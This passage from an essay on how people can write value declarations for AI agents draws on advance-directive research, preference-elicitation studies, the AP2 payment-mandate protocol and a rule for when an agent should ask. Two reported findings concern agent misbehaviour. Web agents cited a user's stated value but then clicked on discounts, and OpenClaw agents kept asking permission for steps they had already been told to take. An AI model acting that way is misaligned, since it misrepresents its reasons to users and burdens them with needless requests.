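None of the four groups did significantly better than the control group in any scenario or for any treatment. This is especially hard to explain for the scenario-based directive, which gave surrogates the patient's own instructions shortly before they made their predictions. Perhaps the surrogates already believed most of what they read, could not apply an answer about one illness to another, or kept to their own view of what was best.

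Discussion also made pairs feel more comfortable and think the surrogate understood the patient better, if the patient had never completed a directive before the study. Families may value that for its own sake. But the surrogates' predictions were no more accurate, so a principal should not judge a declaration by how well understood she feels after going through it with her agent.

The trial could easily have missed a true gain of three or four points in overall accuracy, but it would almost certainly have detected a gain of ten. Each group had about 80 pairs. In a later study of married couples listed by Clayton and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points among husbands and 15 among wives. If the spread was about 16 points in this trial too, the difference between two groups of 80 had a standard error of 16 × √(2/80), or 2.5 points.

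### Why other trials found gains

Bravo and colleagues thought that Ditto's team had done too little. Patients and surrogates had one short discussion session, with no teaching about directives, and patients had to write down their wishes even if they had not thought about their goals. Bravo's team therefore designed a longer programme. A trained facilitator visited each pair twice, showed them where the surrogate's predictions had differed from the patient's answers, helped the patient explain their wishes and offered a booklet for recording them. The pair also attended a group session between the visits.

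The results appeared in Bravo, Trottier and colleagues (2016), *Promoting advance care planning among community-based older adults*. Half of the 235 older adults in the trial received the programme, and 80% of that half had documented their wishes by the end. But their surrogates' accuracy improved no more than the control group's in any of the situations. The exception was a subgroup of pairs who had disagreed strongly at the start, where the programme's surrogates did improve more. This is plausible, since these surrogates had the most to learn, but it comes from only part of the sample. The overall finding counts against the idea that Ditto's trial failed only because it was too short.

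A trial in six Wisconsin clinics found a much larger effect. It used an interview from Respecting Choices, an advance care planning programme, with patients who had heart failure or kidney disease. A trained health professional talked with each patient and surrogate, and they completed a document recording the patient's goals in four situations the disease might bring and how much leeway the surrogate had. Among the 313 pairs who finished the study, kappa across these five items ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 for pairs who had the interview and from 0.07 to 0.28 for pairs who received usual care.

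*Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (Song, Manatunga and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller gain in a trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. Clinic staff led a structured conversation about the illness, the patient's concerns and the decisions ahead. The first session usually took about an hour, and an optional second one took about 15 minutes. Two weeks later, patient and surrogate separately considered two scenarios and chose "prolong life", "comfort" or "not sure" for each. A pair counted as agreeing only if their answers matched in both scenarios and none was "not sure". Agreement rose from 42.4% to 61.0% in the intervention group and from 39.0% to 50.3% in the control group.

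The control group's 11-point rise suggests that answering the questions may itself have prompted people to talk. Also, 49 of the 231 intervention pairs had no second result, compared with only 8 of the 195 control pairs. If the missing pairs had agreed only as often as their group did at the start, the intervention group's lead would shrink from 10.7 points to about 7, which is still a modest gain.

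The outcome measure probably explains much of the difference between these trials and Ditto's. In Wisconsin, surrogates answered questions about the same four situations they had just worked through with the patient. Song and colleagues asked about a broad goal in two situations. Ditto's surrogates had to predict choices about particular treatments across nine scenarios, which requires much more inference. A conversation can teach a surrogate the answer to a question both people expect without helping much with decisions they never discussed.

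The samples also differed. The Wisconsin and dialysis patients were already ill, so the situations were less hypothetical for them. Their surrogates knew little to begin with (kappas were below 0.3 in the Wisconsin control group), which left plenty of room for improvement. Ditto's trial enrolled a broader group of older outpatients, and many of them may have found the illnesses harder to picture.

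Agreement can also rise because the patient changes. Song and colleagues found that patients in the intervention group felt less conflicted about their decisions afterwards. A patient who moves from "not sure" to "comfort" may now match a surrogate who predicted comfort all along, even if the surrogate has learned nothing. Similarly, if writing her page helps the translator decide what she thinks about flying, the agent may match her answers better even if its predictions stay the same. She can check this by also scoring the predictions it made before she wrote the page against her new answers.

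The evidence that hearing patients talk about their values also helps surrogates is weaker than it first appears. Clayton and colleagues list a trial by Matheis-Kraft and Roberto, with 60 pairs and 30 hypothetical decisions, as one in which surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss values. But according to Bravo and colleagues, surrogates who had taken part in a discussion were not significantly more accurate on 27 of the 30 decisions. With 30 tests at the usual 5% level, one or two positive results would be normal even if the discussion had no effect.

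Observational studies of families who had talked on their own initiative disagree. Clayton and colleagues cite a study of 300 pairs by Sulmasy, in which surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the patient had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. In Moorman's survey of 2,750 couples, no type of planning was associated with fewer errors, although surrogates were less often unsure when the patient had discussed their wishes. Families who talk about dying probably differ from other families in ways that also affect accuracy, so these studies cannot replace the trials.

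The trials suggest starting a declaration with a few situations that are likely to recur and stating the goal for each. For the travel page, these might be a cancelled train, a late finish and a trip during the school holidays. The trials give no good reason to expect written general values to guide a human reader in every other situation.

### Life stories and projection

Supporters of life stories can respond to these disappointing results by arguing that the trials tested yes-or-no predictions about treatments, and that knowing a patient's whole story may give someone an understanding that such questions miss. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* tested part of this claim with 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Riyadh, 30 each of married couples, parent and child, and siblings.

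The researchers represented each person's outlook with 47 statements about the end of life, such as "I don't want to die alone" and "I want to die maintaining my sense of humor." Using a method called Q-methodology, respondents sorted the statements into nine levels of priority. Each level had a fixed number of places, so they had to weigh the statements against each other. Each person sorted once for themselves and once as they thought their relative would.

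People's predictions of their relative's ranking correlated at 0.68 with their own ranking, but at only 0.42 with the relative's actual ranking. Adjusting for the predictor's own views reduced the second correlation to 0.26, so about 38% of the apparent accuracy (0.16 of the 0.42) came from views they shared.

If the adjustment was an ordinary partial correlation, these figures also show what a person could have achieved without thinking about the relative at all. Let *x* be the correlation between the two relatives' own rankings. Then

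(0.42 − 0.68*x*) / √((1 − 0.68²)(1 − *x*²)) = 0.26,

which gives an *x* of about 0.35. The figures are averages, so this is only approximate. But it means that people who handed in their own ranking as the prediction would have scored about 0.35, and those who tried to think like their relative reached only 0.42.

Respondents made some specific errors, overestimating how much their relatives minded dying alone and underestimating how much they wanted a member of the clergy present. Spouses were the most confident in their predictions, but siblings' predictions more often fell into the same broad pattern as the relative's own ranking (55% of the time, compared with 38% for spouses). The respondents were young (average age 35) and mostly healthy, so many may never have discussed these matters.

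The study shows that living alongside someone is a poor substitute for asking them. It does not show whether a written life story would help, because nobody read one. The survey study by Park and colleagues comes closer to testing this. In that study, a long interview and survey answers together were far more informative to a model than a self-written paragraph. But that material was much longer than a declaration, and the survey answers were not a story.

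### Whether a model reads better than a relative

The trials measured how much a directive helped people, most of whom had known the patient for decades. A directive may add little to what a husband already believes about the patient. An agent starts with much less information about its user, so the same directive could help it more.

A trial by Pearlman, described by Bravo and colleagues, is consistent with this. It gave 184 veterans either a 52-page planning workbook and a counselling session or the hospital's standard booklet. In the workbook group, healthcare providers became better at predicting the patients' treatment preferences, values and personal beliefs. The patients' surrogates were more accurate only about personal beliefs (67%, compared with 56% in the control group). The providers probably knew the patients less well beforehand than the surrogates did, and they could read any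 directive in the medical record. But the programme also prompted the providers to talk with the patients, so the text alone may not explain their improvement.

Relatives may also read a directive with an aim other than following the patient's preferences. *Conceptualization of Surrogate Decision-making Among Spokespersons for Chronically Ill Patients* found a substantial gap between how surrogates understood their task and how clinicians and researchers did. In another study, which the Riyadh researchers cite, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter who reads that her father would refuse a ventilator may understand his wishes and still choose the ventilator because she thinks it is better for him. A developer, by contrast, can instruct a model to predict what the principal would choose and test whether it does.

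But a model has its own default tendencies and less background than a relative. The translator's sister knows that "home for the evening" means before the children's dinner and that a late train is worse on a Friday than on a Tuesday, but an agent that has only the written text lacks this information.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose 100 principals each write a travel page and then answer 40 booking questions that they did not have in mind while writing. A relative, a stranger and a model try to predict each principal's answers. The model predicts all 40 answers twice, once with the page and once without it. The relative and the stranger each predict 20 randomly chosen answers, then read the page and predict the other 20. To measure the effect of practice, the researchers give some relatives and strangers an irrelevant text instead of the page.

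The stranger is essential, because relatives and models start from different levels of knowledge. Imagine these results:

| Reader | Without the page | With the page | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 68% | 69% | 1 point |
| Stranger | 58% | 64% | 6 points |
| Model | 58% | 70% | 12 points |

Here the model gains twice as much from the page as a person who started from the same accuracy, which would be good evidence that it uses the page better. If the model had reached only 64%, it would still have gained more than the relative, but only because it started from a lower accuracy.

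The researchers should also give the model another principal's page. If accuracy rises just as much, the text helps for a general reason, perhaps by indicating that people care about their evenings, and not because it describes this principal.

Finally, they could assign each principal one of the three formats at random. Instructions leave little to infer, so a careful stranger should follow them about as well as a model can. If models are better at inference, their lead over strangers should be larger with value statements and life stories. If the lead is the same in all three formats, it probably comes from something else, such as checking the whole page before every booking when a person would rely on memory.

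## Asking questions that bring out trade-offs

Whichever format the translator uses, she first has to work out what to put in it. A list of what matters to her, with a rating of how much, may leave a reader unable to decide anything, even though it is an obvious way to start and the ratings will probably be sincere.

### Why ratings settle so little

*Recognizing difficult trade-offs* (Howard, Bansback and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 810 patients aged 50 and over in 20 Canadian family practices. The patients rated how important various things would be to them near the end of life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They also chose how much treatment they would want if they needed life support, among five options, from every possible measure to comfort care only. Three items had a median rating of 10: suffering as little as possible, having more time with family, and not having a prolonged death.

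The ratings were almost unrelated to the treatment people wanted, with correlations ranging in size from 0.03 to 0.13. Howard and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares patients in pairs. It takes the share of pairs in which the ratings and the treatment choices point the same way and subtracts the share in which they point opposite ways. Suppose someone took two patients who differed on both questions and guessed that the one more concerned about a prolonged death wanted less treatment. Even with a correlation of 0.13, the guess would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

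The patients answered both questions in one sitting, so changes of mind cannot explain the gap. The ceiling explains part of it, because an item that most people rate 10 can't distinguish between those people. The treatment options may also have confused people. Merging the three middle options into one raised the correlations, but only to between 0.11 and 0.29.

Howard and colleagues had expected some ratings to be negatively correlated. They thought patients who badly wanted to live as long as possible would care less about comfort, for example, but the two ratings had a slight positive correlation (0.08). The researchers call such patterns inconsistent or illogical. That seems too harsh, since a person can want a life that is both long and comfortable. The patients may have answered truthfully, but because the questions never made them choose between the two, their doctors would still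 not know which one to give up.

The same thing happens with much sicker people. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, 82 frail older patients rated six goals, and most consistently rated five of the six as important.

Ratings also lack units. Suppose an agent has to choose between a product that is better for privacy by an amount Δ*P* and one that is cheaper by Δ*M*. With weights *w*ₚ for privacy and *w*ₘ for money, it should buy the more private product if

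*w*ₚΔ*P* > *w*ₘΔ*M*.

Nobody has said how to measure an amount of privacy, so ratings of 9 for privacy and 8 for money only resemble these weights. Like the ranking on the translator's travel page, they don't show how much money she would give up for privacy. The same omission may be one reason value-based directives did not help the surrogates in Ditto's trial.

Some agent designs still start from ratings. In *ValuePilot (2025)*, 40 people rated the importance of six values and then ranked possible actions in 11 domestic scenarios. The system had to predict the rankings from the ratings. But the participants knew that their stated values should guide their rankings, so the test may overstate how well ratings predict the choices people make on their own.

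A stated priority is easier to use. In *Deep Value Benchmark (2025)*, people learned what a user wanted to do and which of two values the user put first, then predicted which of two options the user would pick. They gave the expected answer in 182 of 200 trials (91%). This was an easy case because the researchers had built each option around one of the values. They also did not test ratings for comparison.

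### What people see before they answer

Asking someone to choose between two goods only helps if they understand what each option involves. In *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* (2020), Heyland, a critical care doctor who also worked on the Canadian survey, describes a fit older woman who told him firmly that she would never want to be on machines. He asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she could recover her former health. She had thought they were talking about prolonging her death, and she no longer knew what she would want.

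Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018), in *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, tested how much such images matter. They recruited 278 women in and around Bonn, with an average age of 53. Each woman rated how likely she would be to want treatment in the same five medical crises, such as pneumonia that required antibiotics or an aneurysm that required surgery. A third of the women imagined being old and frail but mentally clear, and the rest imagined having advanced dementia. Those who imagined dementia were 0.34 standard deviations less willing to accept treatment.

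The 185 women in the dementia group then watched one of two six-and-a-half-minute films, both made with scenes from the same documentary about the same woman. One film showed what she could no longer do, while relatives described what she had lost. The other showed her doing things she still could. Women who saw the second film were 0.45 standard deviations more willing to accept treatment than those who saw the first. The difference was significant only for pneumonia and the aneurysm, where treatment could bring full physical recovery.

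No group answered again without watching a film, so the experiment cannot show whether the favourable film raised acceptance, the unfavourable one lowered it, or both. The women's choices were hypothetical, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. But if the women had written directives that afternoon, their instructions about antibiotics would have depended partly on which scenes they had watched.

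In trials that compared a video with a spoken description, patients who saw the video were much more likely to choose less treatment. *Advance Care Planning in Patients with Primary Malignant Brain Tumors* reports a trial of 50 patients in which 91.3% of those who saw the video chose comfort care, compared with 22.2% of those who only heard the description. In another trial, of 246 heart failure patients, 68% declined resuscitation after a video and a checklist, compared with 35% after a description alone, according to *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions for Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders*. An agent that illustrates options before asking about them has similar influence over the answer, so it should show the good and bad sides of each option to avoid deciding part of the declaration itself.

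Seeing the consequences may also make answers last longer. MDedge's *alzheimers video changes care preferences* reports a trial by Volandes in which older people heard a description of advanced dementia, and some also watched a video of it. Six weeks later, 27 of the 94 people who had only heard the description (29%) had changed their preference, compared with 5 of the 84 who had also seen the video (6%). The retest ceiling was therefore 71% in the first group and 94% in the second. Stable answers aren't necessarily better informed, though, since a vivid film may simply stay in people's minds.

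### What people meant and what they signed

Someone who has thought carefully about the consequences can still write down something other than what they want. Nauck, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *To what extent are the wishes of a signatory reflected in their advance directive*, interviewed 53 people in Germany, aged 55 to 70, who had completed a directive at least three months earlier. Twenty were healthy, 17 had a chronic illness and 16 were palliative care patients. The researchers asked what each person wanted and whether the directive included it, then compared the answers with the document.

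They found specific mismatches for 28 of the 53. One participant wanted effective pain control whatever happened, but had signed a document refusing all treatment. Another would have accepted a feeding tube for no more than three weeks and believed the directive included this limit, but it did not. A third said her two sons would decide for her, but the document named her husband, who had died three years before.

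Some participants may have changed their minds, as their directives were three and a half years old on average. But the researchers asked whether people had put each wish in writing, so a change of mind cannot explain mistaken beliefs about the document. The participants had also volunteered for a study of directives, and 40% had a university degree, so they were probably better informed than most people who sign a directive.

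Most participants said they had read their directive carefully before the interview, but they still missed the mismatches. Stock phrases may make rereading less useful as a check. For 42 participants, the interview and the directive agreed in general terms, mostly about wanting a peaceful or dignified death, but a doctor could not tell from that wording what to do. A principal who rereads her page and finds that it sounds like her may be making the same mistake. A mismatch would be harder to overlook in a prediction. If someone had told the first participant, "Under this document, your doctors would not give you morphine," the error would have been obvious.

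### Preferences that form during the choice

So far, the problem has been that people have preferences but express them badly. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) draws on the psychologists Bettman and Fischhoff to suggest that people may also partly construct their preferences while choosing, from what they see and learn along the way, though this doesn't make their answers arbitrary. A hiker who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a boot, has no preference about it. Once she learns that it affects which terrain is safe, her plans for the summer may give her one.

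Saracay and colleagues divide product features by what a shopper needs in order to form a preference. For price or size, a question is enough. Other features require examples, because people know what they like only when they see it. Still others, such as whether the fabric is viscose or lyocell, require an explanation. The researchers tested this by asking 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and consider ten of its features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants could then state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers counted any preference that a participant wrote down, without checking whether the participant would keep to it.

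The same paper introduces COSHOP, a test of whether agents can help shoppers in this way. Each simulated shopper has a target item taken from a real person's history with clothes, films or books. At first, the shopper has preferences about only a few of the item's features. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one based only on the preferences it has formed by then.

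Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences from the start. When it had to bring them out in conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded a 56% success rate for any type of product or brought out more than 54% of the shoppers' preferences on average. The models asked plenty of questions, but the median number of explanations was zero for every model. GPT-5.2 used one fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

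Part of this failure comes from the test's design, because the simulated shoppers cannot form some preferences from a question alone. An agent that never explains anything is bound to miss those preferences. But even when the shoppers could answer every question, GPT-5.2 reached only 57.0%, compared with 27.7% when they could not. It could ask at most 20 questions about items with dozens of relevant features, so it also had to choose its questions well. Newer models may do better. Still, an agent that acts well on a complete declaration may be poor at helping someone write one.

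### Recording what a person attends to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a more precise way to write down a value. It uses the term *attentional policies* for the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. A value is a set of these criteria that the person often uses together and considers part of living well, not just useful for the choice at hand. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for reconnecting with a close friend may check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough to talk, but only the second criterion belongs to a value.

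They built a chatbot interview to find these criteria. The chatbot asks what people attend to when they make a certain kind of choice. If someone answers with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If they get stuck, it can ask for a story from their own life or about someone they admire. It then writes a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to notice, which the person can edit until they are satisfied.

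The researchers tried the process with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. 97% arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. It took a median of 15 minutes, including a later stage in which people compared values. But participants were describing how a chatbot should answer contentious questions, such as one about abortion, and nobody tested whether the cards predicted the participants' own decisions.

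*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain text leaves too much for a model to fill in. A person who wants "healthy living" may mean vitality and joy in physical activity, while an agent might focus on improving biomarkers. The paper suggests attentional policies as a remedy, but lists as an open question whether they can reliably guide agents in ways users would endorse.

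A value declaration needs to state trade-offs as well as list things to notice. An agent can use the list, unlike a rating, to decide which facts to look up, but two things on the list can still conflict. The method also deliberately filters out criteria that are only means to an end. These usually include price, which an agent with a payment card can't ignore.

### A procedure in four steps

The evidence is stronger for some of the following steps than for others. The studies tested parts of the procedure separately, and none measured how much the resulting text improved an agent's decisions.

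| Step | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Show what each option would lead to | Videos changed patients' answers and, in Volandes' trial, made them more stable | That it works for everyday decisions, and that an agent can present the options fairly |
| Make the principal choose between two goods | Heyland reports a randomised trial in which a planning approach with such questions improved the quality of decisions | That the choices help an agent predict later ones |
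| Ask for the reason, as something to look out for | Nearly all of Klingefjord's participants produced a card | That the reason helps the agent in new situations |
| Read the draft back as predicted decisions | Not tested; Nauck's participants missed errors when they reread their directives | That predictions expose more of these errors |

To force a choice, Howard and colleagues recommend methods such as ranking and discrete choice, in which people pick between whole options that differ in several ways. An either-or question doesn't reveal a trade-off if neither option requires the user to give something up. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making (2026)*, an agent asked a user whether they preferred healthy or indulgent snacks, and the user replied, "Healthier when possible." This shows that the user prefers healthier snacks, but not whether they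 would pay twice as much for fruit.

Software can help choose the next question. *GUIDE* (Tiwari and Jabarian, 2026) adapted each question to the earlier answers and got better investment recommendations within the first few exchanges, though only with simulated users. A model can also suggest reasons for choosing each side of a pair, as in *From Weights to Words* (2026), where the reasons are worded so that they could apply to other choices too. But Edelman and colleagues warn that it then becomes hard to separate the preferences people would report themselves from suggestions they merely accept. The agent should therefore ask for the principal's own reason before offering any.

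### From "privacy and saving money" to a purchase

Suppose the translator has written "I care about privacy and saving money" and wants a robot vacuum cleaner. Her agent finds two that clean equally well. One costs €249 and sends camera pictures and a floor plan to the manufacturer. The other costs €329 and keeps them on the device, but she can't start it from her phone when she is out. Her sentence supports buying either one, so the agent can't use it to choose between them.

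She may not have known that vacuum cleaners take pictures, so the agent first explains these differences, including the inconvenience of the private model. Then it varies the price gap. She picks the private model when it costs €80 more, and again at €120, but switches to the cheaper one at €140. If her limit was between €0 and €160, these three answers have narrowed it to a range of €20. Each further answer would halve the range, if she answers consistently. The first price she saw may have influenced her later answers, so the agent should repeat the exercise on another day with a different starting price.

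Next, the agent changes what she would be giving away. A shop offers €15 off in return for her email address and purchase history, and she accepts. So there is no single price for her privacy. Asked for her reason, she says that her children play in the room the vacuum would film, whereas she doesn't mind a shop knowing what she buys. The agent drafts this text:

> When you buy something for our home, check whether it records pictures, sound or a map of the rooms, and whether it sends them anywhere. I'll pay up to €120 more for one that keeps these recordings in the house, because I don't want recordings of my children on a company's computers. Shops can have my email address and purchase history in exchange for a discount.

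The agent should therefore buy the €329 model. Stating an explicit sum may also make one kind of mistake easier to spot. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents (2026)* describes web agents that cited a value and then followed a generic cue, such as clicking on discounts when the stated value was concern for all people and nature. An agent that talks about privacy and then buys the discounted vacuum has clearly broken the €120 rule.

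Before the translator approves the draft, the agent reads it back as decisions:

| Choice | What the agent would do | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A vacuum for €249 that sends pictures, or one for €329 that doesn't | Buy the €329 one | Right |
| €15 off for her email address and purchase history | Accept | Right |
| A smart speaker for €50 that sends recordings, or one for €200 that doesn't | Buy the €50 one | Wrong, buy neither |
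| Two vacuums at the same price: one private with a sealed battery, one that sends pictures but has a replaceable battery | Unclear, because her page also favours things she can repair | The private one |

The speaker exposes a flaw in the forced choices, which all assumed she would buy one of the two products. She adds a sentence: "If the private one costs more than that and we can manage without it, buy neither and tell me."

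The batteries raise a larger problem, because every new value can conflict with all the others. Six values form 15 pairs, and ten form 45. If money is one of the six, she can avoid most of the questions by giving each of the other five a price. If she would pay €120 to keep pictures at home and €40 for a replaceable battery, her prices imply that she would take the private vacuum with the sealed battery, which matches her verdict. People are not always this consistent, so she should check a few of the implied choices. She may also refuse to price some things, such as evenings with her children, and the agent will need a different kind of instruction for those.

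## Setting limits and saying when the agent must ask

The translator will pay €120 to keep recordings of her children at home, but she won't give up her weekday evenings for any fee. She needs to set those evenings as a limit, which the agent must not cross whatever it could gain. She also has to say when the agent should guess and when it should ask her about decisions her page doesn't settle. A full declaration contains limits, values and asking rules.

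| Part | Example | What puts it into effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No more than €300 a month on the card | Software outside the model, which blocks the payment |
| Value | I'll pay more for things I can repair | The model's judgment |
| Asking rule | Ask me before you turn down a new client | The model, or software that holds the message until she replies |

Software can enforce a limit if it can check something definite, such as an amount, a recipient or the time of a meeting, but only in the places it controls. A calendar that rejects appointments after 18:00 doesn't stop the agent from emailing a client to promise three evening calls.

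### Why a written limit needs interpreting

Instruction files such as OpenClaw's don't block any action, so a limit that exists only as prose works only if the model reads it as the author meant it. Even a short instruction can be hard to interpret. Kusterbeck, a medical writer, describes a patient with diabetes whose directive said "no dialysis". She was later hospitalized with a different illness, amyloidosis, and her kidneys failed when she could no longer decide for herself. Her doctors thought dialysis might help this time, and they and her family struggled to decide whether her refusal still applied.

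Readers also disagree about whether a written condition has come true. *Translation of patients’ advance directives in intensive care units* describes a study of 477 patients who died in intensive care at a German university hospital. Only 13%, about 62 people, had a directive. Clinicians set aside half of these directives because they judged that the patient's state did not meet the conditions in the text. Researchers who later reviewed the records found that 89% of the patients with directives had met the conditions. By that standard, clinicians were wrong about at least 24 of the 31 directives they set aside. The researchers knew when they reviewed the records that every patient had died, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few careless readers.

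An agent faces the same difficulty with "Don't spend more than €200 without asking me." It could buy a chair for €190 plus €25 delivery, two chairs for €150 each in separate orders, or a subscription at €20 a month. In each case, a reader could argue that the agent must ask or that it need not. A program that compares each charge with €200 would block the €190 chair and allow the other purchases. The translator can predict what the program will do, but she probably didn't want it to allow €300 of chairs. To prevent that, she needs a monthly budget as well as a limit on each payment.

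A program would also have automatically applied "no dialysis" to the new illness. Enforced limits therefore suit cases where wrongly blocking an action does little harm or where the principal can quickly lift the limit. A blocked purchase usually meets both conditions.

### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies are building limits of this kind into the payment itself. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. In version 0.2, Google added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google's example is an agent buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

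AP2 uses *mandates*, digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that process it. Both start in an open form that contains the user's constraints and end in a closed form that authorises one particular purchase.

If the user is present, she sees the final purchase and approves it. If she is absent, the process has more steps:

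1. She approves a set of constraints in advance and leaves.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant creates a signed checkout.
3. The agent selects an open mandate whose constraints fit that checkout.
4. The agent produces the closed mandates, which the other parties verify.
5. The payment processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the constraints a user can set on a payment, including a range for the amount, a total budget for repeated payments, and lists of permitted merchants and permitted cards or accounts. For her robot vacuum, the translator could allow a single payment of up to €330 to either of two shops. If the agent misread her page and tried to pay €400, the payment would fail the check.

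None of these payment constraints covers whether a vacuum sends pictures to its manufacturer. The Checkout Mandate can include constraints on the purchase, but someone still has to find out what the product does. The agent also chooses which mandate to use, and AP2's *Flow Examples* leaves the method for choosing outside the specification. If she has signed one mandate for household goods and another for work travel, the agent has to judge which covers a suitcase. The signatures prove what she authorised, which should help in a dispute with a shop. But a purchase within her constraints can still go against her values.

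The translator can't yet count on shops to accept mandates. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, treats AP2 as an optional extension that works only if both the business and the platform support it. *AP2*, a tracking page by the software vendor Lumar, put adoption at the early pilot stage in July 2026, with no upward trend. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, is also still drafting a framework for payments by agents and has asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that three large payment companies are trying to make their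 systems work together. Meanwhile, a prepaid card with €300 on it gives the translator a cruder version of the protection mandates offer.

### Gates, records and requests

Spending caps cover only one of the conditions that matter to people who use agents. Ma and colleagues studied 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found that values clustered on the conditions of a run. Among posts about affordability and resource use, 54.4% concerned what a run consumed or cost, compared with 13.0% of all posts. Among posts about privacy, security and similar values, 46.5% concerned what the agent could access, compared with 8.2% of all posts. Approval points came up about nine times as often in posts about reviewing the agent's work as in all posts.

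The study also recorded whether each post described the value at stake as supported or undermined. The fulfilment rate, the share of posts in which the user considered it supported, was 54.6% overall. It was highest, at 77.3%, for posts about the user's own goals and freedom, and lowest, at 42.8%, for posts about who could use the agent at all. It varied even more with the outcome that users reported, which 44,767 of the posts included:

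| Outcome the post described | Fulfilment rate |
|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent completed the task well | 67.7% |
| What the run cost | 34.7% |
| The effort of supervising the agent | 29.4% |
| Harm or risk to data and systems | 10.7% |

The lowest rates are partly due to the categories themselves. A post about harm to someone's data is unlikely to describe their privacy as well protected, and people probably mention the effort of supervision mostly when it annoys them. The 10.7% is therefore not an estimate of how many users have safe data. The study also counted posts rather than users, so one person's repeated complaints could each be counted.

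GPT-5 mini coded the posts. Six people checked 400 of them, but they could see the model's labels, and the researchers had already used the same 400 posts to develop the categories. Both choices probably make the coding look more reliable than it is. The broad contrast between what agents delivered and what it took to run them is large enough to hold even if a fair number of posts were miscoded, but small differences between categories may not be.

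The users' complaints are more useful than the percentages to someone writing a declaration. Ma and colleagues distinguish three forms of oversight. A *gate* is a boundary the user sets once, which then holds without supervision. A *record* lets the user check the work afterwards. A *request* needs an answer while the agent is working.

Requests for permission caused much of the annoyance. One user's agent kept asking permission for steps the user had already told it to take. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, so the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to authorise each step by hand. Users did not object to approval itself. In posts about human oversight, the fulfilment rate was 67.7%. One user who had delegated outreach emails kept one rule, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise let the agent work on its own.

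Some users thought they had set a limit when they had only set an alert. One had set an alert for messages that used more than 40,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and still saw messages exceed 100,000. Another found that the agent ran up charges by checking 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled. The translator's €300 card limit wouldn't cover these charges if her model provider bills her separately, so she should set a cap with the provider too.

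A user can require the agent to ask before it spends money, but let it make routine purchases without asking if it records them, for example in a list every evening. Each request takes up the user's attention, so it has to be important enough to justify the interruption.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the agent has a best guess about what its principal wants. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of interrupting the principal. If the agent acts on its guess, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the principal pays *c*. It should therefore ask when

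(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

With *p* = 0.8 and an interruption that costs $5, the rule gives different answers for a small loss and a larger one:

| Loss from a wrong guess | Expected loss from guessing | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.2 × $20 = $4 | $5 | Act |
| $60 | 0.2 × $60 = $12 | $5 | Ask |

The break-even loss is *c*/(1 − *p*), or $25. In decision theory, (1 − *p*)*L* is the expected value of perfect information, the most a fully reliable answer would be worth. Some agent designs already use this quantity to decide whether to ask, according to *ACCORD* (2026), which introduces a test for agents that shop and book travel.

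*L* should include only what the principal cannot recover. For a purchase she can return, that is the postage and a trip to the post office. If wrongly turning down the new client would cost her 400 times as much as an interruption, the agent should ask first unless it is more than 99.75% sure that declining is right. The cost of asking also varies, and may range from a few cents for one of ten questions in an evening message to far more than $5 for a question in the middle of a client call.

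The rule assumes that the principal's answer is right, but people misread questions and change their minds. If she gives the right answer with probability *q*, asking leaves an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L* on top of the interruption, so the agent should ask when

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*.

With *q* = 0.95, the break-even loss rises from $25 to about $33. Too many requests can get her into the habit of tapping "approve" on whatever the agent proposes. Then *q* equals *p*, and asking her is useless even when the decision is important.

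The agent also has to know *p*, and it may be overconfident. Suppose it believes it is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. For the $60 decision, it calculates an expected loss of $3 and acts. The real expected loss is $12, which is $7 more than a question would have cost the principal. Overconfidence also raises the agent's break-even loss from $25 to $100, so it will guess when it should ask if the possible loss is between those amounts.

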